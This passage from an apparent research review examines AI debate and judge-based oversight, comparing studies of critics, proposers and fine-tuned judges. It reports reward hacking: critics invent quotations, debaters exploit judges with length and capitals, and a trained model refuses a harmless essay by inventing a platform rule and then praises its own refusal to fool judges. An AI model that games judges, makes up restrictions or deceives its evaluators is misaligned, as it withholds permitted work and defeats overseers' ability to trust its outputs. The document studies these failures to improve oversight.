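The proposer also learned more slowly in the debate run, which complicates even that result. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly will also take longer to find ways to hack the judge. Slower learning alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak, so the critic probably did help, but a run without a critic, at the same learning rate and with half the batch, would make this much clearer.

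Best-of-N can't carry a trick from one question to another, and a test with a fifth of the training questions supports the worry that this limitation matters. With less data, RLVR's training rewards rose far above its rewards on new problems. This gap grew much less when the judge gave the reward. Kenton and colleagues infer that ways of convincing a judge transfer to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does, so a few questions with exploitable flaws could teach a model to hack the judge everywhere.

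### The conditions behind the result

Without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long answers by writing longer critiques, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and led to similar accuracy. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

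This may explain part of the contrast with Wells and colleagues. Their 768-token limit allows about 575 words, almost four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues permitted. But a tight limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Even the short critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a judge they had weakened by restricting its reasoning. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic and slowest when the proposer could rebut the critique. With a rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, since its verdicts were already reliable without one.

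The arguments got worse with the weakened judge. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Kenton and colleagues see the better verdicts as tentative support for longer debates, though neither player behaved as they had hoped. If the players learn new persuasion tactics from every additional turn, turns that help at this scale might do harm in a longer training run.

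Another experiment prompted the players to be dishonest. The proposer was instructed to solve each problem privately, then present a convincing solution with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. At first, its accuracy was very low, and it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. After enough training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary proposer, apparently because solving the problem was easier than defending a mistake.

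Training overrode honest instructions as well. The default prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. When both players had dishonest prompts and the judge was weakened, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training because this worked. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

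These results confirm one worry about the agent score difference, since training did teach a model to disregard the side its prompt assigned. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is a mild test of safety, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as readily as one that had only been asked to.

To find out what was limiting the critic, the researchers trained it on true labels while keeping the solutions fixed. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too unlikely to change its verdict. In either case, a better critic alone would not have solved the problem.

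### Fixed and trained opponents

Training the critic takes a lot of compute and teaches it to exploit the judge, so an untrained critic would be better if it worked as well. The evidence conflicts on whether it does. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics in preliminary debates did no better than having no critic, and conclude that training the two players together is essential. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N study found that a fixed critic helped and that optimising it added no clear benefit.

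The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation of the proposer | Many RL updates | Selection among at most 20 solutions |
| Learning carried between questions | Yes | None |
| Critiques behind a solution's score | One in the main design | An average over 50 |
| Judge | Reasons first, then casts eight votes | Gives a probability in a single token |
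| Fixed critic | A frozen model used through an API | The proposer's own model, without private reasoning |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics | Programming, Lean proofs and grid puzzles |
| Evidence on fixed critics | Preliminary runs without published figures | 28 selected questions and 30 further ones |

The amount of training is one possible explanation. Over many updates, a proposer can learn which errors a fixed critic tends to miss and make more of them. A proposer under best-of-N can't adapt this way. Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. For roughly the first 40% of the run, later proposers won more often against the same critic, as one would expect if a frozen critic gradually falls behind. But they may also have won more often because they were solving more problems.

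The averaging over 50 critiques may matter just as much. If only one critique in ten spots a bug, the bug will go unnoticed nine times out of ten when the proposer faces a single critique. A fixed critic could then look adequate under best-of-N and fail in training even if the proposer never adapted to it.

A third possibility is that the apparent benefit of adversarial training comes partly from having a more capable critic. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions, although they did not study training. Kenton and colleagues' starting model was no better at the problems than the judge, so an untrained copy of it might have been little help as a critic. The trained critic shared its weights with the proposer, so it could improve as the proposer learned more mathematics.

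These explanations are compatible, and both findings may be right for the amount of optimisation each group used. Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive and suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to fool an ordinary one. Kenton and colleagues' word "essential" seems too strong for preliminary runs with no published figures.

A direct test would train the same proposer against each of four critics, keeping the judge and the number of critiques per solution the same. The critics would be the frozen starting model, a more capable frozen model, a frozen copy of a critic from late in training, and a critic that keeps learning. If the frozen late critic did as well as the one that kept learning, capability would be the likely explanation. If the frozen late critic worked at first and then failed, adaptation would be the likely explanation.

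### Scoring the result without the judge

In each of these runs, the proposer has to be scored by something other than the judge that rewards it. Mathematics has known answers to score against, but most tasks that people want oversight for don't. For those tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of known answers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a similar arrangement without debate. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its ratings. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training models to follow general instructions, and the gold-standard judge scored the results.

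Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Models trained on their scores eventually earned almost perfect rewards, but the gold-standard judge, which was included to detect reward hacking, rated these models lower and lower.

With other judges, which reasoned before giving a score, the gold-standard judge's ratings rose along with the rewards, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the higher ratings did not reflect better responses. A trained Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that forbade it, pretend that its response had ended, and then add a favourable assessment of the refusal. For example, when the user asked for a short essay about good habits, the model claimed that the platform did not allow essays. All 100 or so outputs they inspected followed this strategy.

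The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the same model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt to warn it about this pattern, but the pattern still fooled it. The gold-standard judge's ratings had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so a shorter run might not have revealed the problem.

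Testing the smaller judges beforehand would not have given much warning either. The 4B judge that reasoned and the 14B judge that didn't had similar agreement with the gold standard before training, at 85.9 and 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but training against them produced very different models.

The reasoning judges were trained partly to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the resulting models no longer fooled the gold-standard judge. This suggests that a scoring judge is least useful when it closely resembles the judge that gives the reward. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training and was also fooled.

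Zhou found the same with ordinary wrong answers. After Qwen3-4B was trained on its own verdicts, Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of its wrong answers, up from 76%, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, up from 48%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* proposes panels of judges for debate, but Zhou's results from training without an opposing debater are discouraging. When the reward was unanimous approval from three judges from different developers, all three accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%. The model also fooled a larger judge more often, although that judge was not used for the reward.

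The one effective remedy Zhou found was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. This cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%, but that judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. On harder programming tasks, the same rule made a small judge's scores less trustworthy, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy therefore works less well on problems that the judge can't solve, which are the ones people want debate for.

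A second model judge is still useful for detecting when debaters exploit the judge that trains them. If its scores fall while the training rewards rise, the debaters are probably doing so. If both rise, the debaters may have improved or may have learned to fool both judges.

True labels are therefore needed to show that training made the proposer more accurate, that the judge stayed reliable, or that one protocol trained a better model than another. They are also needed to pick the best point to stop training. The labels have to cover outputs from the stage of training in question. Measuring how often the debaters win, or how their writing changes, requires no labels.

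An experimenter can notice a collapse in accuracy by labelling only a random sample of outputs. A sample of 400, each from a different question, estimates accuracy with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Detecting a difference as small as the one between debate and the baseline in Kenton and colleagues' experiment would take well over 3,000 labelled outputs from each method. Even then, if the labels cover only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning will count as correct.

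## Judges fine-tuned on protocol transcripts

Researchers can use questions with known answers to train a judge as well as to check one. Kenton and colleagues suggested that letting a judge practice before the comparison begins might bring out an advantage for debate over direct question answering.

### From transcripts to a frozen judge

The experimenter runs the protocol on a set of training questions and labels each transcript with the side that should win. The experimenter then trains the judge on these transcripts, usually by supervised fine-tuning, and checks its accuracy and calibration on held-out transcripts before freezing it.

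A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To test this, the experimenter groups the verdicts by confidence and calculates the fraction that are correct in each group. Suppose a judge gives 200 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 150 of them right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and its average squared error is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9², or 0.21. If it had given the same verdicts with 75% confidence, the error would have been about 0.19. Confidence matters when it is used as a reward or to calculate the score. As in the example of the doubled log-odds, the agent score difference can change even if every verdict stays the same.

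Training labels can come from the known answers or from people who read the transcripts. A judge trained on known answers learns what tends to accompany the correct side, while one trained on human verdicts learns to predict what a person would decide, mistakes included. Random mistakes do limited damage. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a well-trained judge can still pick the right side, but its confidence will level off at about 90% in the clearest cases. Systematic mistakes are worse, because more data of the same kind wouldn't correct them. If people tended to believe whichever side quoted more, for example, the judge would learn to favor that side too.

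People can give verdicts even on questions nobody has answered, which are the questions oversight is meant for. Their verdicts can also record doubt. This is probably why Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in preliminary trials with one-speech debates, got better-calibrated judges by training on human verdicts than by training on true answers.

### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues did not use GPT-4-Turbo as released because its stated probabilities were overconfident and it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultant was trained to persuade it. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the AI judge in the earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time.

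Frequent agreement with the consultant limits a judge's accuracy. A randomly assigned consultant is right half the time, so a judge that agrees 72% of the time must accept at least 44% of the false answers, even if it accepts every true one, and its accuracy can't exceed 78%. At 90% agreement, the limit is 60%. In a debate, the judge has to disbelieve one of the speakers, so a tendency to agree with the speaker lowers only the consultancy score.

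To make consultancy a stronger baseline, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al. The labels were the original human judges' verdicts, each with a confidence between 50% and 100%. The researchers used the same fine-tuned judge for both protocols, and on held-out transcripts from each, it was more accurate and better calibrated than the released model. They had trained it to write its confidence as a number, but the probability it assigned to each debater's name was better calibrated, so they used that instead.

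Their estimate that about a tenth of these verdicts are wrong may be optimistic. Slides from *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023) give the human judges' accuracy in the experiments of Michael and colleagues as 84%. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, people judged 12% of the debates and 22% of the consultancies incorrectly. The judge's training labels may therefore have been less accurate for consultancy than for debate. For consultancies taken from Khan and colleagues, the judge was also trained to predict, from the first speech alone, the verdict that a person had reached after the third. Arnesen and colleagues defend this by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate and that additional rounds had made little difference in earlier work.

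The debaters started from a version of Llama3-8B-Instruct that can take a whole QuALITY story as input. Their training began with supervised fine-tuning on 2,574 speeches by human debaters and by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, mixed with 1,716 ordinary instructions so that the model could still follow such instructions. The consultants had similar training on consultancy speeches.

DPO training then used debates between copies of the model. In each debate, one debater wrote two speeches at every turn instead of one. Two turns produced four versions of the debate for the judge to score and three pairs of speeches, each pair written from the same prompt. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in the debater's side across the versions containing that speech.

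Standard DPO uses only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by training the model towards this probability that speech 0 beats speech 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

For debate, γ is 7. If the two speeches earn 0.8 and 0.6, the target is about 0.80. With 0.8 and 0.78, the target is about 0.53, and the model learns little from the pair. The method relies on small differences in the judge's confidence being meaningful, so the judge's calibration mattered for training the debaters as well as for scoring them.

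This training ran for two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The final debater won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints (versions saved during training), while the model with only supervised training won 31%.

They then tested the judge on 433 new questions, leaving out any that shared a story with the human-debate transcripts used in training. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the final debaters than with the supervised ones, although nobody had trained the debaters to make the judge accurate. Accuracy in consultancy showed no clear trend as the consultants improved.

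The comparison included two stronger versions of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer. In double consultancy, the judge sees both consultants' speeches together. The table gives judge accuracy across all checkpoints. A question counts as easy if the supervised debater picked the correct side when it could choose. It picked correctly 66% of the time.

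| Protocol | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's lead over single consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. In double consultancy the judge also hears both sides, and accuracy is within two points of debate even though the consultants never see each other's speeches. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody can reply, as after two-turn debates. Some of the remaining difference may be due to unfamiliarity, because the judge had practised on debates and single consultancies but not on double consultancy.

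The fine-tuned judge had trained on speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, so the Llama consultant's writing was also new to it. At first, it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected of a calibrated judge. Arnesen and colleagues can't tell whether the consultant argued badly or the judge was biased against an unfamiliar style.

GPT-4o, which had not been fine-tuned, judged the same checkpoints as a test of whether the models had merely learned the fine-tuned judge's quirks. Win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The final debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the supervised one, whereas the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. These results are good evidence that the debaters' skill wasn't specific to the fine-tuned judge. However, OpenAI developed both judges, and a correlation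 of win rates doesn't show that GPT-4o's verdicts became more accurate.

### Judges that keep training

Other researchers have kept training the judge while the debaters learned. In Anthropic's 2023 update, Ansh Radhakrishnan reports an experiment that started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. For each two-choice QuALITY question, a debater wrote one argument for each answer, without seeing the opposing argument. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debater for convincing the judge, while the judge learned to predict the true answer from the two arguments.

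On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps, or about 23 more correct answers. Both figures are averages over the same debaters, so the improvement seems to come from the judge and not from better arguments. More persuasive debaters did not make the judge clearly more accurate.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large prover and a smaller verifier in rounds. The prover solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the verifier scored each solution. The prompt told the prover either to be helpful and convince the verifier of a correct solution, or to be sneaky and convince it of a wrong one. The verifier saw only one solution at a time, so the setup resembles consultancy more than debate.

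At the start of each round, the researchers trained a new verifier from the same initial weights, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all previous rounds. Half of the solutions were correct, and the labels came from the known answers. The verifier then stayed frozen while the prover trained against it on a separate set of problems. The procedure for training the judge is therefore constant over the whole experiment, but the judge's weights are fixed only within a round.

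Kirchner and colleagues tested how robust the verifiers were by training new sneaky provers against them and counting the steps until one found solutions that were wrong but convincing. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier made with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. How much a judge gains from training on adversarial transcripts seems to depend on its size relative to the debaters.

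In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, so better verdicts become better training data. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had two models argue for and against an answer to a science question over several rounds. A weak model read their final explanations and labelled the answer, and a stronger model trained on the labels. In *Debate helps weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li fine-tuned the weak model itself on true labels, with the debaters' arguments as added context, then used its labels to train the strong model.

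### The case for a separate judge for each protocol

If released models are better prepared to answer questions than to judge debates, a fair comparison might need a separate judge for each protocol, trained on that protocol's transcripts. The argument assumes that released judges are better prepared for some protocols than for others, that training removes the difference, and that people who relied on a protocol would train its judges.

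Released judges seem better prepared for some protocols than others, but this doesn't always put debate at a disadvantage. GPT-4-Turbo's willingness to believe consultants lowered the consultancy score, so training the judge should narrow debate's lead over consultancy. The best evidence comparing debate with direct judging is in Anthropic's update, which reports training both a judge that read arguments and a blind judge that saw only the questions and answer options. The blind judge's accuracy barely changed, from 67.2% to 67.0%, while debate's advantage over it grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. This supports Kenton and colleagues' suggestion for a task with hidden text, but it provides little evidence about tasks with nothing hidden, where a judge that reads no debate could also improve with practice.

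Training may not remove the difference. One protocol may take longer to learn than another, so judges trained on equal numbers of transcripts may not be equally competent. The training method matters too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. A verdict counted as right only if the judge picked the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On solutions from older models, a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 39.4% after DPO. A judge based on Ministral-8B did better with DPO, scoring 56.4% compared with 45.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The better method differed between these base models, and it may also differ between protocols. If so, using one method for every protocol could favour one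 of them.

Whether people would train a judge depends on what they use it for. Anthropic's debate agenda includes an extensively trained judge, so results from untrained judges could seriously understate how well it would perform. But Kenton and colleagues used a released model to supply training rewards in 2026, and a developer who plans to do the same needs to know how that model performs without training as a judge.

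A shared judge, like the one Arnesen and colleagues trained, avoids part of the problem because it uses the same weights for every protocol. Training on consultancies may also help it judge debates. However, the mix of training transcripts becomes a condition of the experiment. About 53% of the transcripts in their mix were debates, and a different mix might have produced a different gap between protocols. A shared judge also has no training on protocols outside the mix, so adding one to the benchmark means retraining the judge and rerunning the old comparisons.

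Training a separate judge for each protocol lets experimenters get the best performance from each, but a difference in scores may then come from the protocol or from the training. An experimenter could measure how much this matters by training a debate judge, a consultancy judge and a shared judge from the same starting model, then testing each on both kinds of transcript. If the shared judge trails the debate judge on debates by about as much as it trails the consultancy judge on consultancies, using it doesn't favor either protocol. If the debate judge also beats the starting model on consultancies, some of what it learned applies to judging in general.

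The argument for separate judges is convincing when the aim is to learn what a protocol can achieve with a well-prepared judge. It is weaker when the aim is fairness, because training removes one inequality but can introduce several others.

### Controls for judge training

One protocol's judge may be better trained than another's because its training data has more transcripts, easier questions or more accurate labels. Using the same training questions for every protocol and labelling them all with true answers removes most of this difference. If the labels are human verdicts, the experimenter can at least match their error rates. For example, if 12% of the debate labels and 22% of the consultancy labels are wrong, reversing about 13% of the debate labels at random raises their error rate to 22%. This doesn't equalise systematic errors, so true answers are preferable when they exist.

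To check whether the judges have been trained on enough transcripts, the experimenter can train them on increasing amounts of data and plot their accuracy for each protocol. If the consultancy judge stops improving after 300 transcripts while the debate judge is still improving at 800, comparing them at 800 underrates debate.

A judge may also learn to recognize superficial features of false arguments instead of weighing the arguments. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened with one of their reward functions, which put being correct (or, for the sneaky prover, incorrect) ahead of being convincing. With that function, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier did not consistently rise from round to round. They hypothesize that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

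Such marks can be good evidence as long as they still distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones. If dishonest debaters in the training set use fewer quotations, a judge that counts quotations will often be right, but only until a dishonest debater learns to quote irrelevant passages.

One control is to test the judge on correct and incorrect arguments by the same author. Singh and colleagues took both solutions in each pair from a single model, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model was better. Kirchner and colleagues mixed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover, and the solution the verifier ranked highest was correct more often in later rounds. For debate, an experimenter could have another model rewrite both sides in one plain style, keeping every claim and quotation. If this lowers the fine-tuned judge's accuracy much more than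 the untrained judge's, the fine-tuned judge had relied on style.

Training can also remove a superficial weakness in a judge. In the same preliminary trials with one-speech debates, Arnesen, Rein and Michael added a sentence to the dishonest debater's speech that either restated the question with the wrong answer or copied the form of a verdict for that answer. Either addition raised the untrained judge's error rate by about 10 percentage points, but neither had an effect after fine-tuning. The experimenters tested only tricks they had thought of, and a debater in training will search for others.

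Finally, the judge may learn the task and stop needing the debate. This is unlikely when the story is hidden from the judge, and Anthropic's blind judge learned nothing from practice on the questions alone that carried over to new ones. In mathematics, however, Mistral-24B improved from 40.8% to 71.4% on Singh and colleagues' pairs after one of the training methods, without reading any debates. If a benchmark compared a debate judge trained on such problems with an untrained judge, debate would get credit for skill that the judge had learned from the labels, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did from true labels.

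The control is a judge trained from the same starting weights, on the same questions and labels and for the same amount of training, but without the debate transcripts. In proposer-critic debate, it should be given the proposer's answer but not the critique. Only the difference between this judge and the one trained on transcripts measures what the debate adds.

A benchmark must also test both judges on new questions. When Singh and colleagues tested judges on new solutions to problems from the training set, nearly all scored higher than on unfamiliar problems, by up to 10.2 points. If a benchmark trains and tests its judge on the same questions, a high score could reflect memory of the problems rather than skill at judging.

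### How long a fine-tuned judge stays valid

A fine-tuned judge has learned from particular writers, but a benchmark may have to score debaters that didn't exist when the judge was trained. Singh and colleagues tested this with solutions from two groups of models. The weaker group came out between June and October 2024, and the stronger group between September 2024 and March 2025. The experimenters trained judges on each group and tested them on both. These are the results for Mistral-24B, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO together:

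| Judge | Solutions from older models | Solutions from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older models | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on newer models | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Every fine-tuned judge was less accurate on the mathematics problems when it judged solutions from newer models. The drops ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points, with the largest for the judge trained on older models. Untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, so part of the drop is because the newer solutions are harder to judge.

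A better way to measure ageing is to compare two judges on the same newer solutions. The judge trained on newer models scored 5.9 points higher than the one trained on older models. Across the judges and methods, the gain from such retraining ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, and from 1.3 to 4.4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The newer group also includes much larger models, so these figures don't separate the effect of age from that of size.

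Out-of-date training was still far better than none. In the table, it added 27 points, while up-to-date training would have added 33. A benchmark could therefore use a fine-tuned judge for some time without its verdicts becoming useless. But a loss of a few points is as large as many of the differences researchers report between protocols, and the loss may not be the same for every protocol.

Giving an existing judge a little more training takes less compute than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on older solutions with DPO and gave them one pass through the newer ones. On newer solutions, the Ministral-8B judge scored 54.9% before the additional training and 54.8% after it, while a judge trained afresh scored 59.2%. For Mistral-24B, the figures were 65.4%, 66.1% and 69.7%. These results suggest that training afresh kept most of its advantage, although Singh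 and colleagues concluded that it largely disappeared for these two judges. The gap between older and newer solutions did shrink, but mainly because the judges got worse at the older ones. The additional training was much shorter than training afresh, so a longer run might do better.

Judging two solutions side by side differs from judging a debate, and none of these models was trained to fool a judge. A debater in training changes much faster than the models that companies release, and it changes toward whatever wins debates. Arnesen and colleagues' judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but two rounds of DPO on an 8B model are a weak test of whether a judge can withstand such training. Kirchner and colleagues' count of the steps needed to fool a verifier more directly measures how long a judge stays reliable against an adversary. However, the count applies only to the attackers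 that the experimenters train, and a more capable prover might find a weakness sooner.

Trained judges can also be tested on new tasks. Anthropic's update proposed training a debater and judge together on tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and continuing to train the debater on a new task. If the frozen judge gave reliable answers on the new task, it would have learned something general about evaluating arguments. Singh and colleagues found the drop on unfamiliar problems even within one kind of mathematics, which suggests that this will be difficult.

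An experimenter can check whether a judge is out of date by labelling new transcripts from the current debaters, training a second judge on some of them, and comparing the two judges on the rest. The check has to cover every protocol in the benchmark. If the second judge is 6 points better on debates and 1 point better on consultancies, using the old judge understates debate's lead over consultancy by 5 points.

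## Comparing results obtained under different conditions

Most arguments about whether debate works rely on a few studies from 2024 and 2025. Of these, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used the most judges, 13 language models. The table lists the conditions of its debate experiment and five others.

| Study | Task | Hidden from the judge | Judge and its training | Debater optimisation | Baseline | Metric |
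|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | QuALITY | The story | Off-the-shelf models, and people | Best-of-N; critique-and-refinement | Question only; consultancy | Judge accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Nine tasks | The article, in three tasks | Four off-the-shelf models | Best-of-4 | Direct question answering; consultancy | Judge accuracy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | QuALITY | The story | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Three kinds of consultancy | Judge accuracy |
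| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | GSM8K | Nothing, but some agents had a calculator | gpt-4o-mini, off the shelf | Prompting only | Judge alone; Propaganda; consultancy | Agent score difference |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Text benchmarks for weak-to-strong generalization | Nothing | A weak model, fine-tuned on true labels | Prompting only | The same training without debate | Performance of a strong model trained on the judge's labels |
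| Engels and colleagues | QuALITY, BoolQ, TruthfulQA, PrOntoQA | The article, where there is one | 13 off-the-shelf models | Prompting only | Three other oversight games | Elo rating |

In their main experiments, no two of these studies used the same combination of task, kind of judge and debater optimisation. The phrase "weaker judge" also covers different handicaps. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list three: withholding a text, using a less capable model, and withholding a tool. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and built the debaters on an 8B model, so the judge's only disadvantage was probably that it couldn't see the story. The judge's success is therefore weak evidence about judges that can't follow the debaters' reasoning.

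Some of the metrics also can't be converted into one another. Lang, Huang and Li's final score measures a strong model trained on the judge's labels. Such a model can outperform those labels, as Engels and colleagues point out, so its score doesn't show how accurate the judge was.

### Three studies that readers often compare

Readers most often set Khan and colleagues' results against those of Kenton and colleagues in 2024 or those of Arnesen and colleagues. These are the conditions that differ:

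| Condition | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Arnesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | QuALITY | QuALITY and eight other tasks | QuALITY |
| Wrong answer on offer | The most tempting one | One picked at random | The most tempting one |
| Main debater model | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Llama3-8B |
| Optimisation | Best-of-16 | Best-of-4 | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
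| What guides it | The probability of beating a stock reply | Gemini Pro 1.5's pick of the most persuasive version | The fine-tuned judge's confidence |
| Judge | Released models, and people | Four released models | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo |
| Rounds | Three | Three | Two |
| Judge questions the consultant | In some versions | Yes | No |
| Order of the answers | Each debate judged in both orders | Random | Random |
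| Debaters compared for skill | 20, from four models | Five, from four models | Checkpoints of one model |

Kenton and colleagues tried to keep a link with the earlier work by adapting Khan and colleagues' prompts, including QuALITY for comparison and reusing GPT-3.5 as a judge. But they also reworded the prompts, removed the thinking tags and the list of steps from the judge's instructions, and rated debaters on opening arguments alone.

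Khan and colleagues found large gains from debate, while Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when comparing debate with direct question answering. The usual explanation is that debate helps when the judge can't see the text. The best evidence for this is in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, which used the same debaters and judges on tasks with and without a hidden text. Even there, the reading tasks differ from the logic problems in more than what the judge can see. The study's two versions of GPQA come closest to isolating the cause, because they use the same questions and differ only in whether the debaters have access to an expert explanation.

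The two studies also got different results from best-of-N, which helped Khan and colleagues' model judges but made little difference to those of Kenton and colleagues. By the standard formula, each turn's KL divergence from the original model is about 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and 0.64 for best-of-4. The scorer, the debater model and most of the tasks also differ. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and Elasky and colleagues decided against trying to reconcile the two papers fully.

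Both studies found that debate beats consultancy when the consultant's answer is assigned at random, and their different word limits make this agreement more convincing. Kenton and colleagues allowed 150 words a turn in both protocols, so their judges read about twice as much argument in a debate as in a consultancy, which alone might have given debate an advantage. But Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words a turn to make the transcripts equally long, and debate still did better than consultancy.

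The comparison with Arnesen and colleagues looks simpler because both teams used QuALITY. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, a model judge scored 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy, a lead of 22 points. Arnesen and colleagues reported 77% and 68%, a lead of 9. Debate's score hardly differs, but the higher consultancy score doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning the judge made it better at resisting consultants.

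Fine-tuning the judge may well explain part of the difference, since GPT-4-Turbo trusted consultants too readily before fine-tuning. But the consultant also changed. An 8B model is probably less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, and Khan and colleagues' judge became more accurate when consultants were less persuasive. Both changes raise the consultancy score, and the published figures are not enough to determine how much of the 14 points comes from each. Running the released GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on Arnesen and colleagues' saved consultancies would help separate the two effects. This would need no new speeches, because their judge never questions the consultant.

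Khan's and Arnesen's teams both found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but not as consultants became more skilled. The trend Khan's team found might have reflected better models rather than persuasion, but Arnesen's team saw the same pattern while following one model through training. Arnesen's team also used a fine-tuned judge, so the pattern doesn't seem to require an untrained one.

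The second study isn't a fully independent replication, though, because Arnesen and colleagues based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues and trained both the judge and the debaters partly on transcripts from that earlier study. If those transcripts had a peculiarity that helped honest debaters, the new models could have learned it. Both studies also used stories hidden from the judge, so neither shows what would happen on mathematics or code.

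Extra rounds of debate made no clear difference to the judge in studies by Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues found the same for rebuttals in 2026. The studies differed so much in their judges, tasks and debater optimisation that no single setting is likely to explain the result. The exceptions come from using the verdicts to improve the proposer, as Kenton and colleagues did with a weakened judge in 2026.

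### When the judge changes the ranking

An interaction occurs when a change of judge or debater condition alters the difference between protocols. In this invented example, the researchers test both protocols with the same model before and after fine-tuning it as a judge:

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 70% | 74% | +4 |
| Fine-tuned | 82% | 80% | −2 |

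The interaction is the second difference minus the first:

(80 − 82) − (74 − 70) = −6 points

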